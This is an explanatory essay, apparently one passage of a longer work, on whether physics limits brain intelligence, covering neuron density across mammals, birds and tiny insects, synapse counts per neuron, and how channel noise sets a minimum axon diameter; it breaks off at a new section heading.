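# Physical limits to intelligence in brains and other substrates, and how densely neurons can be packed

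## The question and the kinds of limit it could mean

The human brain holds about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry and process its signals, in some 1.4 kilograms of tissue. Nobody knows whether evolution could make a much more intelligent brain out of the same kind of cell, and the answer depends partly on physics. Neurons take up space and use energy, and their signals take time to travel. In July 2011 the science journalist Douglas Fox argued in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* that facts like these may keep the human brain from evolving into "an ever more powerful thinking machine". He based the argument on separate lines of research on brain size, wiring and electrical noise rather than on a single experiment.

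### How a neuron passes on a signal

A neuron has a cell body, which contains the nucleus, and fibres that grow out of it. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Neurons and Neural Communication* describes the dendrites as tiny branching fibres that receive messages, and the axon as a skinny tube that sends the cell's own message onward. The tip of an axon meets the next cell at a synapse, usually a very narrow gap. A single neuron may have a thousand or ten thousand synapses feeding into it.

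Each input slightly changes the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane. These changes add up in the cell body, and the neuron fires only if their total reaches a threshold at the point where the axon begins. When it fires, a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down the axon.

The spike depends on ion channels, which are protein pores in the membrane that open and close. An open channel lets through ions, which are charged atoms, of sodium, potassium or calcium. Their movement changes the voltage, which opens the channels a little further along, and so the spike travels down the axon. The cell uses energy to pump the ions back so that the axon can keep firing. At the far end, the spike triggers the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross the synapse, bind to receptors on the next cell and raise or lower its voltage.

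Spikes travel faster in thicker axons, and faster still in axons coated with myelin, a fatty insulation. White matter is mostly long-distance axons. Most of the computing happens in grey matter, which consists mainly of cell bodies, dendrites and synapses.

### Four routes to a better brain

In a box headed "Why We Probably Cannot Get Much Smarter", Fox considered four changes that might make a brain more intelligent. Adding neurons makes the brain bigger, so it needs more energy and its signals have further to travel. Adding links between distant neurons helps them work together, but the extra wiring also takes up energy and space. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but by Balasubramanian's figures, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and increases its speed by only about 40 per cent. Shrinking the neurons fits more of them into the same skull, but leaves each axon with fewer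 ion channels. Heat alone can open a channel, and in a thin enough axon, a single channel opening this way can set off a spike without any input.

The routes also interfere with each other. In a podcast about Scientific American's *How Physics Limits Intelligence* (2011), Fox pointed out that a million thicker axons push the parts of the brain further apart, so signals have further to travel and some of the gain in speed is lost. He said that life that thinks with neurons may have a maximum "not too far off", but that this does not mean humans have reached it.

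The fourth route rests on calculations by Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, and his collaborators. Laughlin told Scientific American that the axons in the brain's grey matter are "pretty close to the physical limit", but he doubted that brain function has a hard limit like the one the speed of light sets for motion. He thought it "more likely you just have a law of diminishing returns", where each further investment is less worthwhile than the last. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later revision of the Scientific American article, repeats the remark unchanged.

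Some press reports distorted the remark. The Irish Times' *Have we reached the limit of our intelligence?* told readers to expect "little if any further improvement" from evolution. The technology journalist Adam Hartley went further in *Humanity may have hit the pinnacle of evolution*, reporting that brains may have reached their maximum capacity for intelligence. Yet the same article quotes Laughlin as observing that brains have both expanded and contracted during evolution, so that "the optimum balance changes with circumstances". This is a reason to doubt that the current optimum is an upper limit.

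Measurements from fly eyes support Laughlin's phrase. In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) recorded the voltage inside light-sensing cells in four species of fly. They worked out how much information each cell transmitted per second and estimated the energy it used. The highest rates ranged from about 200 bits per second in a fruit fly to about 1,000 in a flesh fly. Within any one cell, the energy used per bit fell as the light grew brighter, because the cell uses a fixed amount of energy (around a fifth of its maximum) just to stay ready in the dark. Between species, however, cells with a higher top rate used more energy to stay ready and more per bit, so the flesh fly's fivefold higher rate required more than five times the energy.

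That is evidence of diminishing returns in a single insect cell, where "performance" means bits of information about brightness. Laughlin's extension of it to the intelligence of whole brains is a judgement, which nobody has tested by measurement. *How does energy efficiency shape the organization of brains?* (Laughlin, 2014) also calls many of the limits on the brain's energy efficiency "inescapable". The two positions are compatible because a constraint can permanently set the energy needed for each extra bit without setting how many bits an animal can obtain.

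### Hard limits, design limits and diminishing returns

A hard limit is a value that no design can exceed, because a law of physics or a theorem forbids it. For example, a word spoken into a telephone in London cannot reach New York in less than about 19 milliseconds, because no signal can travel faster than light. *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd, derives hard limits for computers from the speed of light, the quantum scale and gravity.

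A design limit is the best value that one kind of design can reach. For example, propeller aeroplanes lose efficiency as the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound. Refining the propeller does not remove this limit, but a different design, the jet, can fly faster.

When returns diminish, there may be no best value. The tenth hour of revision for an exam adds less to the mark than the first, but it still adds something, and whether it is worth doing depends on what else one could do with the hour.

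The limits of a particular design are often mistaken for hard physical limits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) collects cases from the history of computer chips. One concerns the diffraction of light, which blurs any pattern that a lens projects onto silicon. The standard formula puts the smallest feature at the wavelength divided by about 2.8, even with the best lenses. For the industry's 193-nanometre lasers that comes to 69 nanometres, so features of 65 nanometres should have been impossible. Manufacturers nevertheless used those lasers for the chip generations labelled 45 to 22 nanometres, and later for 14, by shifting the edges of the stencil until the blurred image came out in the right shape. The optics had not changed, but manufacturers had dropped the unstated assumption that the stencil must look like the circuit.

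The argument about brains may contain a similar hidden step. Heat makes ion channels unreliable as a matter of physics, but whether this stops a brain from doing more than it now does depends on how brains use their channels.

A statement such as "the human brain is near its limit" can mean different things. If the limit is hard, no animal with neurons will ever do much better, whatever its anatomy and however long evolution runs, and one clear counterexample would disprove the claim. If it is a design limit, the claim covers only brains built on the present plan. Making any one part bigger or thinner would make the whole worse, but a different arrangement might still do better. For example, rodent neurons swell as the brain grows, and according to Scientific American a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain. Primate neurons stay small, so the human brain weighs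 only 1.4 kilograms. A limit calculated from rodents alone could therefore be correct for them without applying to other brains.

On Laughlin's reading, a larger or busier brain would still be cleverer, and "near the limit" means near the most the animal can sustain. Fox compared this to holding a hand over a flame, which hurts more and more, though no particular second is the last one possible. How much is too much depends on the food supply, predators and the animal's other uses for energy, all of which can change.

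Evolution makes limits of design somewhat harder to distinguish from hard limits, because it cannot start a design over as chip designers can. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert, of the University of Basel, compared this to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. A limit that belongs only to the design might therefore constrain an evolving lineage for as long as a hard limit would, although anyone free to start again with other parts could avoid it.

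### What the parties mean by intelligence

Fox admitted that intelligence is "a loaded word", hard to measure and even to define, and his article uses it in several senses. When he writes about people, he relies on test scores. He cites a brain-imaging study by Martijn van den Heuvel, who found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. Another study, by Edward Bullmore and colleagues, compared how quickly brain areas communicated in 29 healthy people with how well they did on tests of working memory, the ability to hold several numbers in mind at once. When Fox writes about other species, he uses intelligence to mean flexible problem-solving, or what the neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke roughly gauged by the complexity of an animal's behaviour.

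Engineering models of the brain need a measure that is easier to calculate, so they use the rate at which the brain handles information. Similarly, Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, says that any intelligent system is limited by its ability to integrate large amounts of sensory information and compare them with as many memories as possible in the shortest time. Theorists of artificial intelligence tend to define intelligence without referring to a system's inner workings. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, define it as "the capacity to realize complex goals", and general intelligence as success in a wide range of environments. Others have defined that idea formally.

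These quantities don't always rise together. Killer flies, predators about four millimetres long, see at up to 360 hertz, compared with about 60 for humans, according to the University of Cambridge's *Think small*, but they aren't considered more intelligent than humans. A person with pencil and paper can also finish a multiplication that they couldn't do unaided, even though their brain's working memory and processing rate haven't changed. A limit on information per second therefore doesn't set a limit on the goals a creature can reach.

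IQ scores pose a different problem. They rank a person against other people of the same age, so they have no unit for stating a physical maximum. Even if everyone became more capable, the average score would still be 100 after testers recalibrated the test.

Some tasks themselves limit how well they can be done. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, where no brain or other system can improve further once it has found the best move in every position. This hard limit on playing checkers does not limit the player's other abilities.

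The choice of scale affects whether humans appear close to the top. Korteling and colleagues contrast a relative scale, on which humans far outrank other animals, with an absolute one that runs from zero to whatever is physically possible. On the absolute scale, human intelligence may be very limited. They see no law of physics that forbids a much more intelligent system, but their claim covers any arrangement of matter and does not show how to build such a system out of neurons.

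### From packing density to intelligence

The argument from cell size to animal intelligence has several steps. Neurons can only be packed so densely in brain tissue, which limits how many a brain can have. That number limits how much information the brain can process, and therefore how intelligent the animal can be. Parts of this argument are common in neuroscience. *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, links more neurons per unit of brain mass to a higher capacity for processing information. *Brain death criterion and organ donation*, a German medical article from 2020, makes nearly the whole argument. It says that the number of cortical neurons, their density, the distance between them and the conduction speed of their axons together determine a brain's processing capacity, which is expressed in general intelligence.

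Sentences like these mean that more of one thing goes with more of the next. The claim about limits also requires that the next thing cannot rise unless the one before it does. Evidence for the first statement is often no evidence for the second. For example, tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but someone who has stopped growing can still gain weight.

By itself, a limit on neuron density only weakly limits the number of neurons, since that number is density multiplied by volume. A larger brain can hold more neurons at the same density, and elephants have far larger brains than humans. If human brains cannot grow, the reason must be energy, signal delay or the width of the birth canal, so the argument from density to number depends on those constraints.

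A brain could process more without extra neurons if its signals travelled faster or fewer of them were wasted. Roth names two factors behind intelligence across species, the number of neurons in the cortex and how fast they work. Extra neurons may do work that doesn't make an animal smarter. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times the size of a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter, perhaps because a bigger body has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control.

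The last link is the hardest to defend. If only one of two people with equally good brains has learned algebra, that person can solve many problems the other can't. Fox's article ends with ways around the limit that require no change in the brain. Honeybees accomplish together what no single bee could, and humans pool what they know through language, writing and the Internet. Fox suggested that working together in these ways had reduced the evolutionary pressure for greater individual intelligence. If he is right, human brains may have stopped improving for a reason largely unrelated to the minimum size of a neuron.

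## How densely neurons can be packed

One of Fox's four routes to a better brain was to shrink the neurons and fit more of them into the same skull, which can work only if the tissue has room for more. A brain's packing density is the number of neurons in each cubic millimetre or milligram of tissue. It varies several-thousandfold between animals, and the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is far below the top of the range.

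### Counting neurons

A human brain has too many neurons to count one by one, and their density varies too much from place to place for a few slices to represent the whole. In the mouse, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) reports over 155,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in the main visual area of the cortex, more than twice the figure for most other areas. In 2005, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent got round this problem with the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns a brain into a uniform liquid, so that any drop represents the whole.

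The researchers first grind a preserved piece of brain in a detergent solution. *All brains are made of this* explains that the detergent breaks the cells' outer membranes but leaves the membranes around their nuclei intact, so the tissue becomes a suspension of loose nuclei. A dye that sticks to DNA makes the nuclei glow under a fluorescence microscope. The researchers shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples, and scale the count up to the full volume. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports using four samples of 40 or 100 nanolitres, with a target of 60 to 300 nuclei in each. If 100 nanolitres contain 100 nuclei, half a litre contains 500 million.

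That gives the number of cells of all kinds. To count the neurons, the researchers add an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, and work out what share of the nuclei contain it. If 40 per cent do, the 500 million cells include 200 million neurons.

*Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* points out that the method assumes that no nuclei get lost and that every cell has exactly one. The Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely also cautions that not all types of neuron make NeuN, and that its level changes as a neuron matures. Still, the results are similar to those from stereology, an older technique in which researchers count cells in a systematic sample of thin slices.

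Counting nuclei also shows how big neurons are on average, including the axon and every branch of the dendrites. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compare this to working out the average size of peaches in a bowl from the size of the bowl and the number of stones, since each peach has one stone. The method works in the brain because the other cells, mostly glia (support cells), vary little in density from species to species. Densely packed neurons are therefore, almost by definition, small neurons, and most of a large neuron's size comes from its branches.

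### How many neurons humans have

By the usual estimates, the human cortex has 16 billion neurons and weighs 1,233 grams, including white matter, which works out to about 13,000 neurons per milligram. The cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, has 69 billion neurons. The brains used for these estimates weighed 1,509 grams on average, which leaves at most 276 grams for the cerebellum and everything else outside the cortex. The cerebellum must therefore have at least 250,000 neurons per milligram, nearly 20 times as many as the cortex.

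Without the white matter, the density of the cortex is higher. *Of mice and men* gives about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre for the human temporal cortex, at the side of the head, and about 137,600 for the same region in the mouse. (A cubic millimetre of brain weighs roughly a milligram.)

The figure of 86 billion neurons is an average from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reconstructed the individual counts from the published averages and got 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. An average of so few brains could easily be off by chance. His 95% confidence interval, based on the counts' standard deviation of 8.1 billion, suggests that the true average for men is probably between 73 and 99 billion.

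A second team, led by Lent, had used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. The women averaged 67 billion neurons, and the highest count among them was below the lowest among the men. Goriely found no good evidence that sex, age or brain weight explained the gap. He thought undetected errors in one or both laboratories might also explain it, and concluded that nobody knows how many neurons the human brain has.

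Lent (2025) defends the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, although his own team produced the lower counts. He stresses how difficult it is to study human brains after death, but he also recommends caution in using such estimates.

The dispute matters less for packing density, because the men's brains were also heavier. Dividing average neuron count by average brain weight gives about 57 million neurons per gram for the men and 52 million for the women. Individuals differ more than that: one woman had 72 billion neurons in a 1,014-gram brain, or 71 million per gram, and another had 62 billion in a 1,386-gram brain, or 45 million per gram. Counting errors and shrinkage in old age may account for some of this difference, but none of the five women had any cognitive impairment. If the numbers are right, one healthy human brain can have over 50% more neurons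 per gram than another.

Counts for the cortex alone are no more settled. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had about twice as many as others. Figures for the density of neurons in the human cortex are therefore best treated as accurate to within a factor of about two.

### Primates and rodents

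Herculano-Houzel and colleagues compared the weight of the cortex with its number of neurons in 41 species of mammal. In primates, the weight grows as the number of neurons raised to the power 1.087, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 12 times as heavy. That is close to the tenfold increase expected if neurons were the same size in every species. For all the other mammals in the sample, including rodents, the power is 1.688, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons is 49 times as heavy.

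The difference between primates and rodents increases as brains grow. With a hundred times the neurons, a primate cortex would have about half its original density, while a rodent cortex would have about 4 per cent. In primates, the cerebellum does not become less dense as it gains neurons. The same may be true of their grey matter, since *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that its volume grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons (a power of 0.918, with a margin of error that includes 1). In rodents the power was 1.587.

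Fox's 45-kilogram rodent brain comes from this rule. The figure goes back to a study of primates whose abstract Bownds (2007) reproduced on his blog. In that study, a hypothetical rodent with 100 billion neurons would have a 45-kilogram brain and a 109-ton body. No real rodent has close to that many neurons, so the calculation extends the rule far beyond the animals measured. It is better read as an illustration of how steeply rodent brain mass rises with the number of neurons than as a prediction about giant rodents.

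According to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, hoofed animals such as pigs and antelopes follow much the same rule as rodents for the brain as a whole, and so do afrotherians, a group that includes the elephant shrews. These lineages separated around 90 to 110 million years ago, which suggests that the rule is old and that primates departed from it.

The smallest primates have about the same density of neurons in the cortex as other mammals with a cortex of that size, so primates did not diverge by shrinking their neurons. But as primate brains grew, their neurons hardly grew, and monkeys came to have three to five times as many cortical neurons as rodents or hoofed animals with a cortex of the same weight. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that an early genetic change loosened the link between the number of neurons and their size. They expect the change to be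 in the genes that control how large a neuron grows, but have not identified it.

Humans have more cortical neurons than animals with far larger brains. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) gives 12 to 16 billion for humans and 6 to 11 billion for whales and elephants. An elephant's brain can weigh 6 kilograms and a sperm whale's more than 9.

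### Birds and reptiles

Some birds pack their neurons even more densely. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. Parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and the crow family also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. As a result, large-brained birds have forebrain neuron counts similar to those of primates with much bigger brains.

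The commentary *Bird brains* suggests that evolution may have favoured birds with more neurons per gram of brain because a heavy head makes flying harder. Whatever the cause, birds' higher neuron density shows that primate density is not the highest a vertebrate can reach.

It is less clear whether a brain as large as a human's could be as dense as a parrot's, since the bird brains in question are at most the size of a walnut. In favour of the idea, *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance* (Ströckens, 2022) notes that in songbirds and parrots the mass of the pallium grows in direct proportion to its number of neurons, so the neurons do not get bigger as the brain does. If this held up to 1.4 kilograms, a brain of that mass would have about twice as many neurons as a human one. But no bird's brain weighs even a tenth as much, and extending a rule that far is as risky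 for parrots as it is for rodents.

In the largest survey so far, *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) compared 251 species of mammals, birds and reptiles, combining their own neuron counts for 107 reptile and 37 bird species with earlier data. They found that mammals and birds have about 20 times as many brain neurons as reptiles of the same body size. Mammals' brains are only about eight times as large as those of comparable reptiles, and birds' about six times, so the rest of the difference comes from denser packing. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has about 83 million brain neurons, half as many as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird.

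Kverková and colleagues detected only four major changes in more than 300 million years of evolution in the number of neurons that an animal of a given size has. These occurred with the first mammals, the first birds, the primates and the "core land birds", a group that includes hawks, owls, parrots and songbirds. The researchers also found that neuron numbers rise with brain mass along the same line in monkeys and apes as in core land birds, so the two groups evolved a similar relation independently. Parrots and songbirds, taken separately, have more neurons than primates with brains of the same mass.

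Kverková and colleagues take the small number of changes as a sign of strong constraints. That is a fair reading, but the constraints were overcome four times, each time leaving the animals with more neurons for their size, which suggests a design limit rather than a hard one. The survey also shows why density alone is a poor measure of ability. Across all these animals, density falls as brains get larger, so the densest brains are mostly small.

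### The smallest brains

Insects pack their neurons far more tightly than any vertebrate. *Scydosella musawasensis*, a beetle about a third of a millimetre long, is the smallest free-living insect known. For *Structure of the Brain of the Smallest Coleoptera* (2022), Makarova and Polilov cut its entire head into thin sections and rebuilt the brain on a computer. They report a brain volume of 0.045 nanolitres and about 9,500 cells, averaging 1.25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in diameter.

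A volume of 0.045 nanolitres is 45,000 cubic micrometres, or a little under 5 cubic micrometres per cell. That is about 210 million cells per cubic millimetre, roughly 8,000 times the density of human temporal cortex.

An insect's brain has a rind of cell bodies around a core of fibres and synapses. Makarova and Polilov estimated the total of 9,500 cells by measuring the area of the rind on ten evenly spaced sections, counting the nuclei there and working out the average size of a cell. They then calculated the total from this size and the volume of the rind. The published numbers are consistent if each cell takes up a cube 1.25 micrometres wide, because the rind, at 42 per cent of the brain, would hold about 9,700 such cubes. A small error in the width would matter, because volume varies with the cube of the width. At 1.4 micrometres, the rind would have room for only about 6,900 cells.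 The total also includes any glia whose nuclei lie in the rind. The estimate is still plausible, because a related beetle, *Nanosella*, has about 8,000 brain cells in a body only slightly larger, and no likely error would bring the density anywhere near that of a mammal.

The size and shape of cells limit how many can fit in a given volume. Balls poured into a box and shaken fill about 64 per cent of the space. A ball 1.25 micrometres across has a volume of about one cubic micrometre, so a cubic millimetre would hold roughly 600 million of them, three times the beetle's density. Stacking the balls in neat layers would fill 74 per cent of the space, and soft cells could squeeze together more closely still. A brain packed to the maximum would be useless, because its fibres and synapses would have to fit into the gaps between the cell bodies.

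*Megaphragma* wasps, which are about a quarter of a millimetre long and develop inside the eggs of other insects, save even the space that cell bodies take up. Late in the pupal stage, most of their neurons lose their nuclei and cell bodies and survive as axons and dendrites. Polilov (2017), in *Anatomy of adult Megaphragma*, found about 4,500 nuclei in the brain of the pupa but only 254 in that of an adult *Megaphragma amalphitanum*. The isotropic fractionator, which counts nuclei, would miss nearly all of the adult's neurons.

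*Extremely small wasps independently lost the nuclei in the brain neurons* (Polilov, Hakimi and Makarova, 2023) reports the same loss of nuclei in two species of *Camptoptera*, which belong to a different family of wasps. Their brains have about 600 nuclei, and fibres and synapses make up about 95 per cent of the volume, compared with 60 per cent in most insects. The adults still fly and behave in complex ways, so the neurons must work, but nobody yet knows how well or for how long they can work without a nucleus.

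The wasp *Megaphragma amalphitanum* and the beetle have brains of almost the same volume. If the pupa's 4,500 nuclei are a fair guide to the number of neurons, the wasp has only about half as many neurons as the beetle, but each has around 9 cubic micrometres of fibres and synapses, compared with about 3 in the beetle. In the one case where evolution removed the cell body almost entirely, the freed space therefore seems to have gone into connections rather than extra cells. This comparison can't prove much, though, because beetles and wasps differ in too many other ways.

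### What fills the rest of the tissue

Human temporal cortex has about 39,000 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron. A round cell body 15 micrometres across would fill less than 5 per cent of that volume. Even at this size, cell bodies packed as tightly as balls shaken together in a box would number about 360,000 per cubic millimetre, 14 times the actual density.

Axons, dendrites and synapses take up most of the remaining room, and glia and blood vessels take up some of it too. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* reports 2.3 other cells for every neuron in the human samples and 0.6 in the mouse. Much of this difference is due to the neurons, which are more than five times as dense in the mouse. Multiplying the neuron densities given earlier by these ratios gives about 59,000 other cells per cubic millimetre in humans and 83,000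 in mice, or only about 1.4 times as many in the mouse.

A human neuron takes up more space than a mouse neuron largely because it has longer branches. According to Mahon, neurons in the upper layers of the human frontal and temporal cortex have dendrites with about three times the total length of those on similar mouse neurons. These dendrites also have about 1.3 times as many spines per unit of length. Spines are the small knobs that receive most of a neuron's excitatory inputs. A human neuron therefore has roughly four times as many spines as a mouse neuron, in tissue where neurons are about a fifth as dense.

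### More cells or more connections

Synapse density varies much less than neuron density. Mahon cites a comparison of 25 primate species, including humans, in which two regions of the cortex had about 256 million synapses per cubic millimetre. This density varied only 1.9-fold between species, although brain weight varied about 500-fold.

If the number of synapses in a cubic millimetre of cortex is fixed, adding neurons leaves fewer synapses for each one. Human temporal cortex has 256 million synapses and 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, or about 10,000 synapses per neuron. Doubling the neurons to 51,400 would leave each with about 5,000. At the neuron density of mouse cortex, each would have under 1,900. At the density of the beetle's brain, each would have about one, and a neuron with a single synapse can do little more than pass on what it receives.

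These totals are rough. Dividing synapses by neurons in the primate comparison gives about 4,850 synapses per neuron for humans, half the figure above, because its count of neurons per cubic millimetre was higher. Another estimate, based on the number of spines on a single large neuron in the upper layers, is about 20,000. The argument holds for any of these figures, because doubling the number of neurons halves the synapses per neuron as long as the total number of synapses stays the same.

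Among living primates, species with larger brains tend to have more synapses per neuron. In the lower part of the temporal cortex, macaques have about 2,160 synapses per neuron, chimpanzees 2,885, gorillas 3,550 and humans 4,850. Synapse density hardly differs between species, so those with more synapses per neuron have more thinly spread neurons. The trend is less reliable outside the primates. In the sensory cortex, for example, mice seem to have more synapses per neuron than rats, even though a rat's brain is about four times as heavy.

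Adding neurons at a fixed synapse density would still have some value. The same 256 million synapses would be divided among more cells, each of which could respond to something different, but each cell would combine fewer inputs. The better arrangement depends on the task, and the human brain uses both, with neurons packed very densely in the cerebellum and much more sparsely in the cortex.

Synapse density is not a hard limit either. Published values for mammals range from about 250 million to 1,000 million synapses per cubic millimetre, with little relation to brain size. Some of this fourfold variation may come from differences in how laboratories count synapses. But if even part of the variation is real, a cortex could have more neurons than the human cortex without each neuron having fewer connections.

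The density of neurons in human cortex is far below the geometric maximum for cell bodies. If the density increased, the average neuron would lose most of its connections long before the cortex reached that maximum. Packing in more neurons without losing those connections would require smaller synapses or thinner fibres.

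## How thin a nerve fibre can be

Thinner axons would leave room for more neurons and need less membrane and energy. But cortical axons are already thin. The local branches of pyramidal cells, the main large neurons of the cortex, average 0.3 micrometres across (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007, *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*). Many fibres in the cerebellum average 0.2 micrometres, and some pain fibres are only 0.1. Simulations suggest that an axon much thinner than 0.1 micrometres would fire by accident so often that its real spikes would be lost among the false ones.

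### How a spike travels and why channels open at random

As a spike travels, current from the active stretch of axon flows forward inside the fibre and raises the voltage of the resting membrane ahead. Some sodium channels there open, and the ions they let in raise the voltage further and open more channels. Once this feedback sustains itself, the stretch produces a full spike and sends current onward. The sodium channels then shut and stay shut for a moment, which keeps the spike from turning back. Potassium channels open later and let potassium out, which returns the voltage to its resting level.

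The fewest channels are active at the leading edge of the spike, where the voltage has only begun to rise. The leading edge also determines how fast the spike moves, so a few channels opening early or late can change its speed.

Each channel is a single molecule, and the heat of its surroundings constantly jostles it. When researchers isolate one under the tip of a tiny glass tube and change the voltage across it, the channel flickers open and shut, and the voltage changes only how likely it is to be open. Laughlin told Scientific American that the mechanism is like a spring, and that a stiffer spring would reduce the flicker but the neuron would need more energy to switch the channel.

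Neurons get a dependable signal from undependable channels by using many of them. If N channels are each open with probability p, independently of one another, the average number open is Np and the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative fluctuation:

relative fluctuation = √((1 − p)/(Np))

If each of 100 channels has a 50 per cent chance of being open, about 50 are open at any moment, give or take 5, so the fluctuation is 10 per cent. With 10,000 channels it is 1 per cent, so a hundred times as many channels reduce the noise only tenfold. The fluctuation is also proportionally larger when few channels are open, as at the leading edge of a spike. If each of 10,000 channels has a 1 per cent chance of being open, the fluctuation is about 10 per cent.

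### Why thin axons suffer twice

Thin axons have fewer channels to average over. The distance a voltage change spreads along an axon grows with the square root of the diameter. The area of membrane it reaches is that distance times the circumference, so the area grows as the diameter to the power 3/2. If the channels are equally dense, halving the diameter divides the number within reach by about 2.8.

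Each channel also has a larger effect in a thinner axon, because the axon's input resistance (the voltage change per unit of steady current) is higher. For a long cable, input resistance varies as the diameter to the power −3/2, so halving the diameter makes the same current change the voltage about 2.8 times as much.

The membrane values in one of Faisal and Laughlin's models allow a rough estimate of that shift. Suppose one sodium channel opens, with a typical conductance (a measure of how easily ions pass) of 20 picosiemens and about 100 millivolts driving the ions through. The voltage would rise by less than 1 millivolt in an axon 1 micrometre wide, by about 8 millivolts at 0.2 micrometres and by about 19 at 0.1. A rise of around 15 millivolts is often enough to start a spike. The real shifts are usually smaller because most channels close before the membrane has charged fully, but in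 a thin axon even part of the rise can open neighbouring channels.

### The simulated limit

In 2005, Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin simulated this process in model axons based on a squid's axon and those of rodent pyramidal cells. The models followed the random opening and closing of individual channels, using laboratory data on real channels. False spikes became significant, which the researchers defined as more than one every 50 seconds, at a critical diameter of 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres. Earlier theorists had put the threshold higher. The BioNumbers database entry *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes the researchers' explanation that the new models had better data on single channels and allowed for the several closed states a channel can be in.

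The critical diameter was 0.15 micrometres for the mammalian axon. For the squid axon, a second entry, BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, lists 0.3 micrometres but quotes the paper as giving 0.2. With either figure, the two critical diameters are within a factor of two of each other, even though the axons are very different and the squid's works at 6 °C and the mammal's at about 36 °C.

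*Axon size matters*, a short account of the 2005 work, reports that below the critical diameter, the rate of false spikes rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner. In earlier simulations, described in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2002) modelled fibres one millimetre long with 60 sodium channels per square micrometre. At that density, a fibre 0.1 micrometres wide has fewer than 20 sodium channels per micrometre of length. Below this width, a single open channel could start a spike, and the fibres produced more than five false spikes per second. Doubling or halving the channel density made little difference.

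In the 2007 simulations, communication broke down once axons were as thin as 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The thinnest axons anatomists had measured were about 0.1 micrometres wide, which Faisal and Laughlin took as support for their limit.

Laughlin said in Scientific American that axons became "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres (0.15 to 0.2 micrometres), but in the technical work false spikes only begin to appear at roughly that width. In the 2007 study, a model axon 0.2 micrometres wide had only about one false spike per second. Even that rate was high for the width, probably because the model combined squid channels with a less leaky mammalian membrane.

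The article's other figures fit better. It reports that the brain's smallest axons produce about six false spikes per second, close to the 2002 result for fibres just under 0.1 micrometres. It adds that slightly thinner axons would produce more than 100 per second, which is plausible if the rate rises exponentially as axons get thinner. Width alone does not set the rate, though. A false spike can start anywhere along an axon, so a longer axon should produce more. Cold should also increase the rate, because channels stay open longer.

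### Errors in timing

Noise can corrupt a message in ways other than false spikes. In their 2007 study, Faisal and Laughlin sent the same input 60 times into a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide and 2 millimetres long, so any differences between runs came from the channels alone.

The standard deviation of spike timing was 0.38 milliseconds where the spikes started and about 0.6 milliseconds at the far end. Some of this variation built up gradually, as slightly more or fewer sodium channels opened at the leading edge. The rest came from sudden jumps of several hundred micrometres, which could happen when several channels ahead of a spike had opened by chance and already raised the voltage there.

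Earlier spikes also affected later ones, because a population of channels takes many milliseconds to lose the traces of past activity. As a result, spikes produced by the same part of the input sometimes split into early and late groups across runs. The information in each spike fell from about 3.5 bits at the start to 2.6 at the end, a loss of roughly a quarter over 2 millimetres. Some thin fibres run for a centimetre, and Faisal and Laughlin estimated that a cell at the far end could detect coincident spikes with a precision no better than 5 to 10 milliseconds.

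However, fewer than 1 per cent of spikes died out before reaching the end, even in simulated axons 0.08 micrometres wide, because many channels would have to stay shut at once to stop a spike already under way. Simulated axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable in every respect.

Laboratory recordings broadly agree with the simulation on timing and failures. Radivojevic, Franke and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking individual action potentials throughout mammalian axonal arbors*, grew rat cortical neurons over hundreds of tiny electrodes and followed single spikes along their axons. Arrival times varied by about 0.1 milliseconds per millimetre travelled, and none of more than eight million spikes failed. In the simulated axon, the variation grew by 0.22 milliseconds over 2 millimetres, about the same rate. The comparison is only approximate, because this variation depends strongly on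 an axon's width. It also does not test the predicted rate of false spikes.

### How well one channel can detect voltage

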